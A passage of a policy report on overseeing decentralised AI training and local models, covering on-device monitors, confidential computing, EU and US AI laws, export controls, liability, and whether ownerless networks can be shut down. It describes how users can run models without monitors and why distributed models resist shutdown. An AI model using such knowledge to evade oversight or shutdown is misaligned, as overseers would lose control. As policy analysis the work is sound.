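The two experiments also differ in when the developers removed the data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training data from the start, while Moonshot began with a finished base model and changed only the later stages of training. Filtering from the start might therefore have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability further, but it would also have meant retraining a model with almost three trillion weights, which few companies would do for a safeguard that the law doesn't require.

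### Could the computer monitor its own user?

In principle, a user's own computer could do the monitoring that a host would otherwise do. A program on the machine would run each prompt and answer through a classifier, block the dangerous ones, and perhaps report them. A classifier with a billion weights would take up about half a gigabyte, a small part of a gaming card's memory.

Making people use the monitor would be much harder. The owner of an ordinary computer can choose to run the model with software that has no monitor. A law could require the makers of popular software to include one, but much of this software is open source, so anyone could publish a version without it. The monitor would also need regular updates to recognise new dangers, and an owner could refuse them or keep the computer offline.

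Games consoles are designed to run only programs that the manufacturer has approved, and the hardware checks for this approval. To apply the same rule to AI models, manufacturers would have to stop people from running any unapproved software on their graphics cards, including the software that scientists and programmers write every day. Existing cards would be unaffected.

Monitoring would also greatly reduce privacy. People use local models for medical questions, legal documents and diaries because nobody else can read what they write. A monitor that only blocked answers could keep this material on the machine, but one that reported people would have to send some of it elsewhere. It would also make mistakes. If people sent a billion prompts a day to local models and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would report 100,000 innocent prompts daily.

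Apple's experience suggests how the public might react to monitoring on their own devices. In 2021 the company announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Critics objected that governments could later demand that Apple search for other things, and the company abandoned the plan in 2022. A general monitor for AI prompts on home computers would lack the narrow purpose that almost everyone supports, and no one controls the software on a home computer as tightly as Apple controls the software on its phones.

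Voluntary monitoring is more realistic. A company could install it on its employees' machines, and the makers of popular apps could switch it on by default. Many people never change default settings, so this might prevent accidents and some impulsive misuse. It would do little to stop someone who chose a local model to avoid being watched.

### Confidential computing can help or hinder oversight

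On rented chips, who can see the prompts depends partly on the hardware. Confidential computing runs a job inside a trusted execution environment, so customers don't have to trust the chip's owner with their data.

The same feature can help a regulator if the approved software includes safeguards. Suppose a marketplace allowed only workspaces that contained a particular model and a classifier. Remote attestation would prove that both were running. The classifier could block dangerous requests without showing the prompts to the chips' owner, the marketplace or the government. This would give the user more privacy than an ordinary hosted model, whose company can usually read everything.

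But if the customer chooses the software, confidential computing also hides any misuse. The chips' owner could no longer inspect the memory after a complaint, and could truthfully say they couldn't know what the customer was doing. The marketplace would still have its billing and technical records, but could learn little from them about what the customer used the chips for.

The effect on oversight therefore depends on who decides what may run inside the protected area. A marketplace that insisted on approved software would lose customers who wanted to run their own models, including many with good reasons, such as hospitals and researchers. It might reasonably limit the rule to customers who rent many chips. The rule would have no effect on gaming cards without trusted execution environments, and such cards are common in the machines that individuals rent out.

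### What scale still limits

One person with a gaming graphics card can ask a local model as many questions as they like, and no authority is likely to find out. If a single answer could do great harm, for example by supplying a missing step in making a weapon, limits on compute would come too late. Data removal is worth pursuing despite its limitations because this kind of danger depends on whether the model contains the knowledge at all.

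Many other harms depend on volume. Someone who wants to defraud millions of people or attack thousands of companies at once needs to run many copies of a model, or at least run a few almost constantly. If each weight takes up about half a byte, a thousand copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 19,000 H100s, worth almost a billion dollars including their servers. Whoever sold or rented out that many chips would know about it, and could ask questions or refuse.

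Smaller models weaken this control considerably. A thousand gaming cards, each running its own model of up to 40 billion weights, would cost about $2.5 million at the 2025 price. At full power they would draw around half a megawatt, no more than many commercial buildings do. The seller would notice such a large order, but the buyer could give an innocent explanation, such as rendering films.

Some large-scale misuse also needs little compute. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. The cheaper model didn't get as far, but someone could make more than 8,000 attempts with it for $10,000. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for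 about $1,000 each. A cloud provider would see both as small, ordinary purchases.

Peer-to-peer inference could in theory supply the compute for larger operations without any seller, but a large number of owners would have to lend their chips, and those chips are becoming more valuable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Owners who can rent out their chips at a good price have less reason to lend them for free. A network could pay owners, but the payments would leave a record of who was buying large amounts of compute.

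## Whom can the law hold responsible?

The law can usually hold a company responsible if it organises a decentralised training run or publishes the model under its own name. People who only contribute computers have almost no duties under AI law, and if no company is behind the network, regulators may have nobody to approach. The strictest duties also apply only above a compute threshold far higher than any decentralised run has reached so far. Covenant-72B is a good test of these laws because it had an organiser, anonymous contributors and an open licence.

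### The laws and their triggers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. That threshold comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, but the Act itself sets a higher one of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable or influential enough.

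The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

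The two main American laws both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a developer's revenue now determines whether it has the additional duties of a "large frontier developer". The National Law Review gives the cut-off as $500 million a year. Both states require large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

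| Law | Compute trigger | Who has the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | About 10²³ FLOP (a guideline) | The provider | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | The provider | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

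The revenue test makes the American laws poorly suited to networks. In early 2026, Bittensor, the blockchain behind Covenant-72B, was paying its projects about $360 million a year in tokens. Even if a court treated the whole blockchain as one company and every token payment as revenue, Bittensor's revenue would be too low for it to count as a large developer, however much compute it used.

### Who is the provider of Covenant-72B?

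Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the European Commission's figure for a general-purpose model, and the model generates text. It is therefore probably a general-purpose model under EU law, and somebody should have a provider's duties. The American laws don't apply, because their threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, about two hundred times what the training run used.

The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, showing the text as of 30 July). Covenant AI fits this definition well because it designed the run and published the model under a name taken from its own.

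The Commission's guidelines also say that the provider in a joint project is typically the coordinator, or alternatively the consortium itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A website that hosts the model for download doesn't become its provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

The contributors are almost certainly not providers, although their machines did nearly all the computing, because they didn't design the model or publish it under their own names. This seems fair to someone who lent a server for a week, but it means the people who held copies of the weights during training had no duty to keep them secure.

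The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for them. Covenant AI was a company that earned tokens from its projects, so its free release was probably commercial. A group of hobbyists with no income could argue that its release was not commercial and that the Act therefore doesn't cover it.

### What the open licence changes

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the weights and basic technical information are public. Covenant-72B has such a licence, Apache 2.0, so Covenant AI probably didn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission adds that an exempt provider must not make money from the model. The company's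 tokens might count as making money from it, but the company didn't charge anyone for using the weights.

The provider's three remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and cooperate with the authorities. The summary would be easy to begin, since Lidin and colleagues name the main source of text, a public web collection called DCLM. They also describe the final phase, which used about 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics, with earlier web text making up the rest.

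But Covenant AI could describe only the text it supplied. The scoring system let nodes train on additional data, so the company couldn't be sure its summary was complete. The problem is worse for Teutonic-I, whose contributors each chose their own data in private. A network that has to publish a reliable summary would need to control what its members train on, or at least make them declare it.

The exemption would not cover the uncopyable models that Pluralis researchers have proposed, because the weights would not be public. The provider would have to prepare the full documentation even for a fairly weak model. This requirement is reasonable, because outsiders can examine an open-weight model themselves but would have to rely on the provider's account of an uncopyable one.

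### The same run at 100 times the compute

A run 100 times as large would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is almost five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half the American one. At the same price per operation, it would cost roughly $200 million.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. An organiser would normally know before training began that the model would pass it. Covenant AI, for example, lengthened its schedule instead of lowering its target for training tokens, so the total compute was predictable even though the membership was not.

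It is also unclear whether losing entries in a contest like Teutonic-I's count toward the Act's threshold, which refers only to the cumulative computation used for a model's training. The same question arises on a smaller scale for Covenant-72B, where including the updates that the validator rejected would raise the total by about 44%. That could matter for a run near a threshold.

Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP lose the open-source exemptions and take on additional duties on testing, incidents and security. The security duty covers the physical infrastructure as well as the model.

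This duty would be the hardest for a permissionless network to meet. Every node in Covenant-72B held the full weights, on a machine whose owner the company might not be able to identify. An organiser could hardly call such a model secure during training. To comply, it would probably have to approve each participant or use a pipeline in which each contributor holds only part of the model. Either change would make the network easier to regulate, so this duty could affect large decentralised training runs more than the testing duty would.

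A network could also avoid becoming a provider by improving an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a network could use 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it, twice the total compute used to train Covenant-72B, without becoming its provider. A network that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its changes. The rule protects thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is weakest for reinforcement learning, where a network can add important abilities with relatively little compute.

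### If there is no company

Suppose the same network had run without Covenant AI, using published software and validators chosen by token holders. Somebody would still have to put the finished weights online. If that person used a pseudonym, the Commission might have a provider in theory but be unable to identify anyone to fine.

The guidelines' alternative is to treat the consortium itself as the provider. This works well for ten universities with a contract, but it is harder to apply to 70 blockchain identifiers, which may not form a "body". American courts have treated some loose groups as legal persons. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* notes that federal courts have allowed people to sue a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group whose members govern a network by voting. A regulator could still struggle to collect a fine from a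 DAO, or to find members who could carry out an order to test the model.

The American laws hold whoever trained the model responsible, rather than whoever published it. This could help when nobody officially releases a model, but in a network, many people can say they did only part of the training. A court would probably look first at whoever designed the training run and accepted or rejected the updates.

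### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer duty could identify people who rent computers for a network, whether or not the network has a company behind it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal also covered resellers and carried civil and criminal penalties.

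Cloud companies would also have had to report some AI training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty would have applied when a company knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that a foreign customer might be training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

The Department of Commerce's proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers never became final. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still lists it as a proposal. The rule rested on two executive orders. The government has since revoked the 2023 order, which dealt with AI training, but the older one, from the last days of Donald Trump's first term, could still support the identity checks.

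Even a finished rule would have missed much of a decentralised run. It left out American customers and foreign cloud companies, and it couldn't reach people who used their own machines. A cloud company would have had little reason to report the renter of a single Covenant-72B node. A chip-rental marketplace such as Vast.ai might count as a cloud provider or reseller, and it already has customer accounts. On the blockchain-based Akash, it is less clear who would have to check anyone's identity.

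Storage might have been a better place for the checks. Each Covenant-72B participant needed their own storage at Cloudflare, so they were all customers of one American company, wherever their chips were. Identity checks there could have produced something close to a membership list, although a future network could choose a foreign storage company.

Seferis and Fist point out that cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. Checking these details would add a modest cost for large companies but a much greater one for someone who rents out two graphics cards from home, so a rule for marketplaces should make the marketplace responsible for the checks.

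### Export controls and remote access

Export controls apply to scattered computers as much as to data centres, because a chip needs permission to leave the country whatever its buyer plans to do with it. Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to remain important but suggest focusing them more on memory speed and on the networking equipment inside servers, which matter even when the links between sites are slow.

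The controls are much weaker for rented chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that for nearly twenty years, companies have worked on the understanding that providing cloud computing isn't an export. A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may therefore be able to rent one in another country. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) called this a gap in the law, because the Commerce Department can't require a licence for renting chips this way.

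The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by giving the department that power. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

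A training network might not fit that definition. If a Chinese organiser designed a run and American chip owners joined it, the owners would run the software and send back updates, so the organiser would never log in to their chips. The organiser would still get much of the benefit of renting the chips, but a law about cloud services might not cover an exchange between volunteers. Remote access rules are also useless once the weights are public, because people in any country can download the model without using the chips that trained it.

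Broader chip rules have changed often. PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reported in March that the Commerce Department had withdrawn a draft rule that would have required approval for advanced chip exports worldwide. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) links the withdrawn rule to plans to replace parts of a January 2025 AI export framework.

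### Registering large chip holdings

None of the laws in the table requires anyone to register chips or get a licence to own them. The closest American precedent, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, now revoked, required owners to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The reporting threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, counting only machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A scattered network of any size would not have been covered, because its machines were in different places and had slow connections.

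A registration law could instead count all the chips that one person or company owns. This would cover a developer who secretly spread chips over many sites, but not a volunteer network, where each owner has only a few. Counting every chip used for the same job, as MIRI's draft treaty does, would cover both. But someone would have to add up the chips, most obviously the organiser, so the law would again depend on the network having an organiser.

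Requiring a licence to own chips would burden owners much more than requiring them to register their chips. A licence is hard to justify for small holdings, because their owners can lawfully use the chips for almost anything.

### Liability for harm

Liability law could make developers pay for harm their models cause, even if no regulator noticed the training run. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Both are difficult to prove when someone else downloaded the model, perhaps removed its safeguards, and misused it.

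Suing the contributors would be harder still. Covenant-72B was trained in roughly 5,500 rounds with about 17 accepted updates in each, which makes more than 90,000 updates in total. No expert could show a court that a harmful answer came from a particular one. The organiser is a more realistic defendant because it chose the data and decided to publish the model, but a start-up may not have enough money to pay for a serious accident. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers may not be willing to cover a model that its developer can't withdraw.

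The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a victim has to prove that the software was defective and caused damage, but not that the producer was careless. It covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which excludes Covenant-72B. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model to promote its business could therefore be liable, but a true volunteer project probably would not be.

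### The American bills of late 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further than the state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, but none is law.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create this regulator without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people.

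All three proposals work best with a company like Covenant AI, and none seems designed for a project without one. Evaluators need an office to visit and staff to question, and victims need a developer to sue. Requiring approval before release could at least bind whoever uploads the official version, including a volunteer. But participants in a run like Covenant-72B's already have copies by the time of release, so approval would have to come before training.

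### What Tornado Cash can and can't tell us

The closest legal test of a network without an operator involves Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. A mixer pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money went where. Tornado Cash consists largely of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In 2020, its developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts.

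The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in 2022. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the government found that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. Three court cases followed, one about the software and two about the people who wrote it.

| Case | Question | Result | Status in December 2026 |
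|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Loon v. Treasury* (United States) | Can the government sanction the smart contracts? | No | The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 |
| Roman Storm (United States) | Did a developer commit crimes? | Guilty on one charge, no verdict on two | Request for acquittal undecided when last reported; retrial set for April 2027 |
| Alexey Pertsev (Netherlands) | Did a developer launder money? | Guilty | Under appeal |

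In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case about the software. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions* that the sanctions law covered "property", and that the court didn't consider the unchangeable contracts property. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own these contracts because nobody could change them or stop others from using them.

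The American criminal case is unfinished. A jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of a charge about transmitting money without a licence, but couldn't reach a verdict on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry him on both. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) says the judge moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. Congress may change the law in the meantime. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect software developers from prosecution.

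The Dutch court was stricter. It sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024. He "consciously accepted the significant chance" that deposits came from crime, according to a translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* that people still use the contracts and Pertsev can't change them, so he could remain responsible forever for what strangers do. The fund, which campaigns for developers like Pertsev, says the appeal court has not set a date for the hearing, which may take place in 2027.

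The American ruling on sanctions would give little protection to a training run like Covenant-72B. BCLP points out that the ruling may not apply if a group can still change its network or exclude people from it, and Covenant-72B had people with this kind of control. Unlike a smart contract, which can run on its own, a training run needs such people to make decisions for months.

Finished open weights are a closer match, because nobody can change every copy or stop others from using them. But weights do nothing until somebody runs them. Enforcement can therefore target the person who ran the model or the company that hosted it. The person who ran it may be easier to find than the author, and is usually more to blame for the harm.

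The criminal cases matter more for authors, but they apply only partly to AI models. Storm's conviction depended on a law that requires money transmitters to have a licence. No such licence exists for training or publishing an AI model, so a prosecutor would need a different offence and would often have to prove what the author knew. Pertsev's case shows that a court may accept fairly general knowledge of misuse as enough. But Tornado Cash mainly helped to conceal money, while a general-purpose model has many lawful uses.

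If courts applied the Dutch reasoning to AI, it could also put developers who test their models at a legal disadvantage. A developer who released a model after finding that it could help build weapons would have "consciously accepted" a risk, while one who never tested it could more easily plead ignorance. A legal duty to test would remove the advantage of not testing, but today that duty applies only to models far larger than any decentralised one.

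### Does scattered training make compute thresholds obsolete?

Critics argue that compute thresholds will stop working as training spreads out. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, begins with an older objection, that a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise the threshold, developers can soon build equally capable models below the new limit. The article gives the example of some models with 8 billion weights that matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after its release.

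A second objection is that a developer can hide the full size of a training run by dividing it among facilities. The article argues that such a developer can even learn from the threshold in a know-your-customer rule how much work each facility can do unnoticed. According to the article, nobody knew at the time whether training would work across data centres with different owners or across different kinds of hardware. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have since shown that both are possible, though only for fairly small models.

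Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Seferis and Fist have a similarly modest aim for detection. They assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. They consider it safe enough if monitoring forces an evader to take three years or more, because the model will be out of date when it is finished.

Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates thresholds for models from thresholds for customers or sites. The EU and the two states count the compute that went into a model, wherever the chips were, so a developer who divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among a thousand buildings has the same duties as one who uses a single building. Scattering the chips makes a run less efficient, so the law may cover some weak models, but it doesn't exempt strong ones.

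The critics are right about rules that count each customer's or site's compute separately, such as the cluster rule in the revoked executive order or a know-your-customer rule that ignored small customers. Adding up related jobs would help only where cloud companies hold the records and share them.

More efficient training undermines compute thresholds more than scattered training does, because it keeps lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Some lawmakers have responded by adding a financial test. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, eventually combined a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, and the laws that followed use revenue. Such tests exempt small companies, but they would also exempt a network of volunteers that built something dangerous cheaply.

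The EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities suits decentralised models better than a compute threshold does. The Commission could designate a decentralised model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP if tests showed unusual abilities. If the weights are open, a government can run those tests without anyone's permission, but by then the model is already public.

Hyperdimensional objects more fundamentally that strict rules on models could drive development underground, as drug laws did with drugs. For now, the EU requires so little of small open-source projects that they have hardly any reason to hide. That could change if lawmakers required approval before training, but this is also the measure most likely to work on a network whose members all receive the weights.

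## Can a network without an owner be shut down, and should it be?

No government appears to have tried to shut down a decentralised AI network, so the best evidence comes from crackdowns on other peer-to-peer networks. Those cases suggest that authorities could stop most of today's training runs, which still depend on a company or a few servers, but couldn't recall a finished model that people have already downloaded. People also disagree about whether anyone should have an off switch, since whoever holds it could stop useful models as well as dangerous ones.

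### The no-off problem

A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But it also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

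Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that nobody could shut down a model that ran on a network of independent owners. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a network keeps running as long as the remaining nodes can hold the whole model between them. To stop it, the owners would all have to withdraw within a short time. Long, whose company Pluralis later trained Pluralis-8B, calls this the "no-off problem".

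Suppose a model is split into ten stages, each held by ten different nodes. If each node had a 50% chance of being removed by authorities, the chance that every stage would still have at least one node would be (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰, or about 99%. Authorities would have to remove about 90% of the nodes to reduce that chance to 1%. The remaining network would be slow, but new nodes could copy the stages from the old ones. If every node held the whole model, one remaining node would be enough to keep the model running.

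Payments would make a shutdown harder. Long expects owners to be reluctant to give up earnings from a valuable model, and outsiders would have to resist replacing those who left. A very capable model might also persuade people to contribute more machines. Kryś and colleagues add that the problem is worse for AI agents, which can act as well as answer questions.

### Is there a network without an owner yet?

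In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found that no training network was fully decentralised, and this still seems to be true. Long lists five properties that large-scale decentralised training needs. No system had all of them in 2024, though the two large runs of 2026 came closer.

| Property | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Works over ordinary internet connections | Yes, though probably fast ones | Yes |
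| Can train a model too large for any one node | No | Yes |
| Nodes can come and go | Yes | Yes, except the company's own |
| Nodes can have very different hardware | Not shown | Yes |
| Withstands malicious nodes without a central node | No, a validator chose the updates | No, the company controlled admission and averaging |

In smaller tests of the Pluralis system, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated hardware differences of up to ten to one between nodes.

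The last property matters most for an off switch, and it is difficult to achieve for training. Bitcoin's computers don't need a referee because they can verify one another's work almost instantly, but checking a training update by repeating it takes as much computation as producing it. Long explains that nobody has an effective way to prove, with little computation, that a node did its share of a frontier-sized run, partly because of rounding differences.

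Networks still use verifiers that everyone has to trust. *SENTINEL* (2026), a proposal for catching dishonest nodes in a pipeline, places trusted verifier nodes between the stages. The method scored above 90% on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. But an authority that found the verifiers could order their operators to shut them down.

Psyche, a network built by the start-up Nous Research, has gone furthest in replacing the organiser with software. *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes training runs that smart contracts on the Solana blockchain coordinate without human intermediaries. A regulator could still begin with Nous, though, because the company decided which models to train. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* also says that Nous would screen the computer owners during the test phase and open the network to everyone later.

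### What happened when governments cracked down on other networks

Bitcoin miners are computers that earn coins by doing the calculations that secure the currency's blockchain. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China banned mining in June 2021 and that the network's total computing power fell by 38% that month. This was roughly China's share, which suggests that most Chinese miners switched off together. But the network kept running, and many machines moved abroad. By the end of the year, the network's computing power had almost fully recovered.

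China's share of Bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. The later figures below come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) and two reports titled *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026) from Hashrate Index, a mining company's data service.

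| Date | China's share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% (reported) |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

China's true share of mining probably never reached zero. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many had kept mining and disguised their location, then became less careful. Underground miners also used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. The two most recent figures may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones, but China was still the third-largest mining country five years after the ban.

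Falling income has recently done more lasting damage to the network than the ban did. By mid-2026, the network's computing power was about 12% below its December 2025 peak. Philpot attributes this mainly to Bitcoin's price falling by about half, which made older machines unprofitable. Bans also don't always reduce mining in the countries that impose them. In Venezuela, mining grew by about 20% in one quarter even though the government had just reaffirmed its nationwide ban, probably because the state does most of the mining itself.

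A court can shut down a file-sharing company without stopping the network its software uses. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, kept its index of songs on its own servers, so a court order was enough to stop it in 2001. But LimeWire used Gnutella, a network with no central index. In October 2010, an American court ordered LimeWire's company to disable the program. Within weeks, an anonymous group had released a version that didn't need the company's servers, and many users moved to FrostWire, another program for the same network.

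The order still had an effect. The market research firm NPD found that 9% of American internet users were sharing music through peer-to-peer programs at the end of 2010, down from 16% three years earlier. Legal services were also improving, so LimeWire's closure explains only part of the decline. A network's software can keep working even after the network loses many of the casual users who made it large.

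In 2014, investigators took down GameOver Zeus, a botnet (a network of infected computers) that criminals controlled remotely and used to steal more than $100 million. Its 500,000 to one million machines passed commands to one another, so there was no central server to seize. Investigators instead joined the network and fed the machines false addresses until they connected only to computers that the investigators controlled. Courts also let them block the botnet's backup channel. A month later, almost none of the infected machines were communicating with the criminals, but most were still infected, and a new version of the malware had appeared.

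The botnet was fragile because its machines trusted information from any other member and their owners had never agreed to take part. But the members of an AI network would want to keep it running, and its builders already expect hostile nodes.

### How AI networks differ

Training a large model is easier to disrupt than mining or file sharing. LimeWire ran on any home computer, and a miner exchanges very little data. A Covenant-72B node needed an expensive server and a connection that could carry terabytes a day, although better methods are reducing the traffic.

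The nodes also have to agree on the current version of the model. If half the members of a file-sharing network disappear, the others can still exchange complete songs, but when a training network splits into two equal groups that can't communicate, each group trains a different model with half the compute. The groups could later choose one model, but the work on the other would be largely wasted.

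Each copy of a finished model with open weights is complete and needs no updates, and removing one copy doesn't affect the rest. An authority that wants to prevent a decentralised model from spreading should therefore act during training. In a run like Covenant-72B, even that may be too late for the latest version, because every participant already has it.

### Where outside pressure could work

The companies and people around a network are easier to find than its nodes. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in decentralised AI had raised about $145 million from investors. Many of the organisers therefore have offices and bank accounts.

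| Target | What it could do | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Storage company | Close the accounts that nodes use to exchange updates | Nodes that move to another company or connect directly |
| Website that hosts weights | Remove the download | Every existing copy |
| Token exchange | Stop trading the network's token | Volunteers, and nodes that accept other payment |
| Code repository | Remove the network's software | Installed programs and copies on other sites |
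| Known operators | Stop validating, coordinating or admitting nodes | Any group that can agree on new operators |

Removing code is probably the weakest measure. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, removed Tornado Cash's software after the US sanctioned the service in August 2022, but a cryptography professor soon reposted it, and GitHub restored the original the following month. Pressure on exchanges could be more effective against a network that pays its members in tokens, since many would leave if they couldn't sell them. A fall in the token's price alone may not be enough to shut a network down, as Bittensor survived one after Covenant AI left.

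Combining several measures would work better than using any one alone. A training run that lost its storage, its validator and its income in the same week would probably stop, at least for a while, but a determined group could restart it from a saved copy.

Long suggests an emergency measure similar to the GameOver Zeus takedown. If a training run became dangerous, outsiders could join it repeatedly and contribute bad updates. This would be easiest in a network that asks members for a deposit and checks only some of their work. Suppose a node saves $1 by faking a task, and the network checks one task in 50. A deposit of $50 makes cheating unprofitable, because a faked task loses $1 on average and gains 98 cents. A government trying to stop the run wouldn't care about profit, and 10,000 false tasks would cost it about $10,000 in lost deposits.

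Better checking of updates, which a network needs against vandals, would also keep the authorities from sabotaging it. Long thinks that physical measures, such as cutting communications, might then be the only ones left. Covenant-72B's validator would probably have rejected many of the bad updates, but a government could have ordered the validator shut down. Sabotage also has no effect on a finished model.

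Chips could in principle have an off switch that doesn't depend on the network. Ansari describes a proposed "Global Compute Pause Button", which combines chip registries, offline licences and limits on a chip's total operations. But no AI chip on sale has the licensing function it would need.

### Agents that rent their own compute

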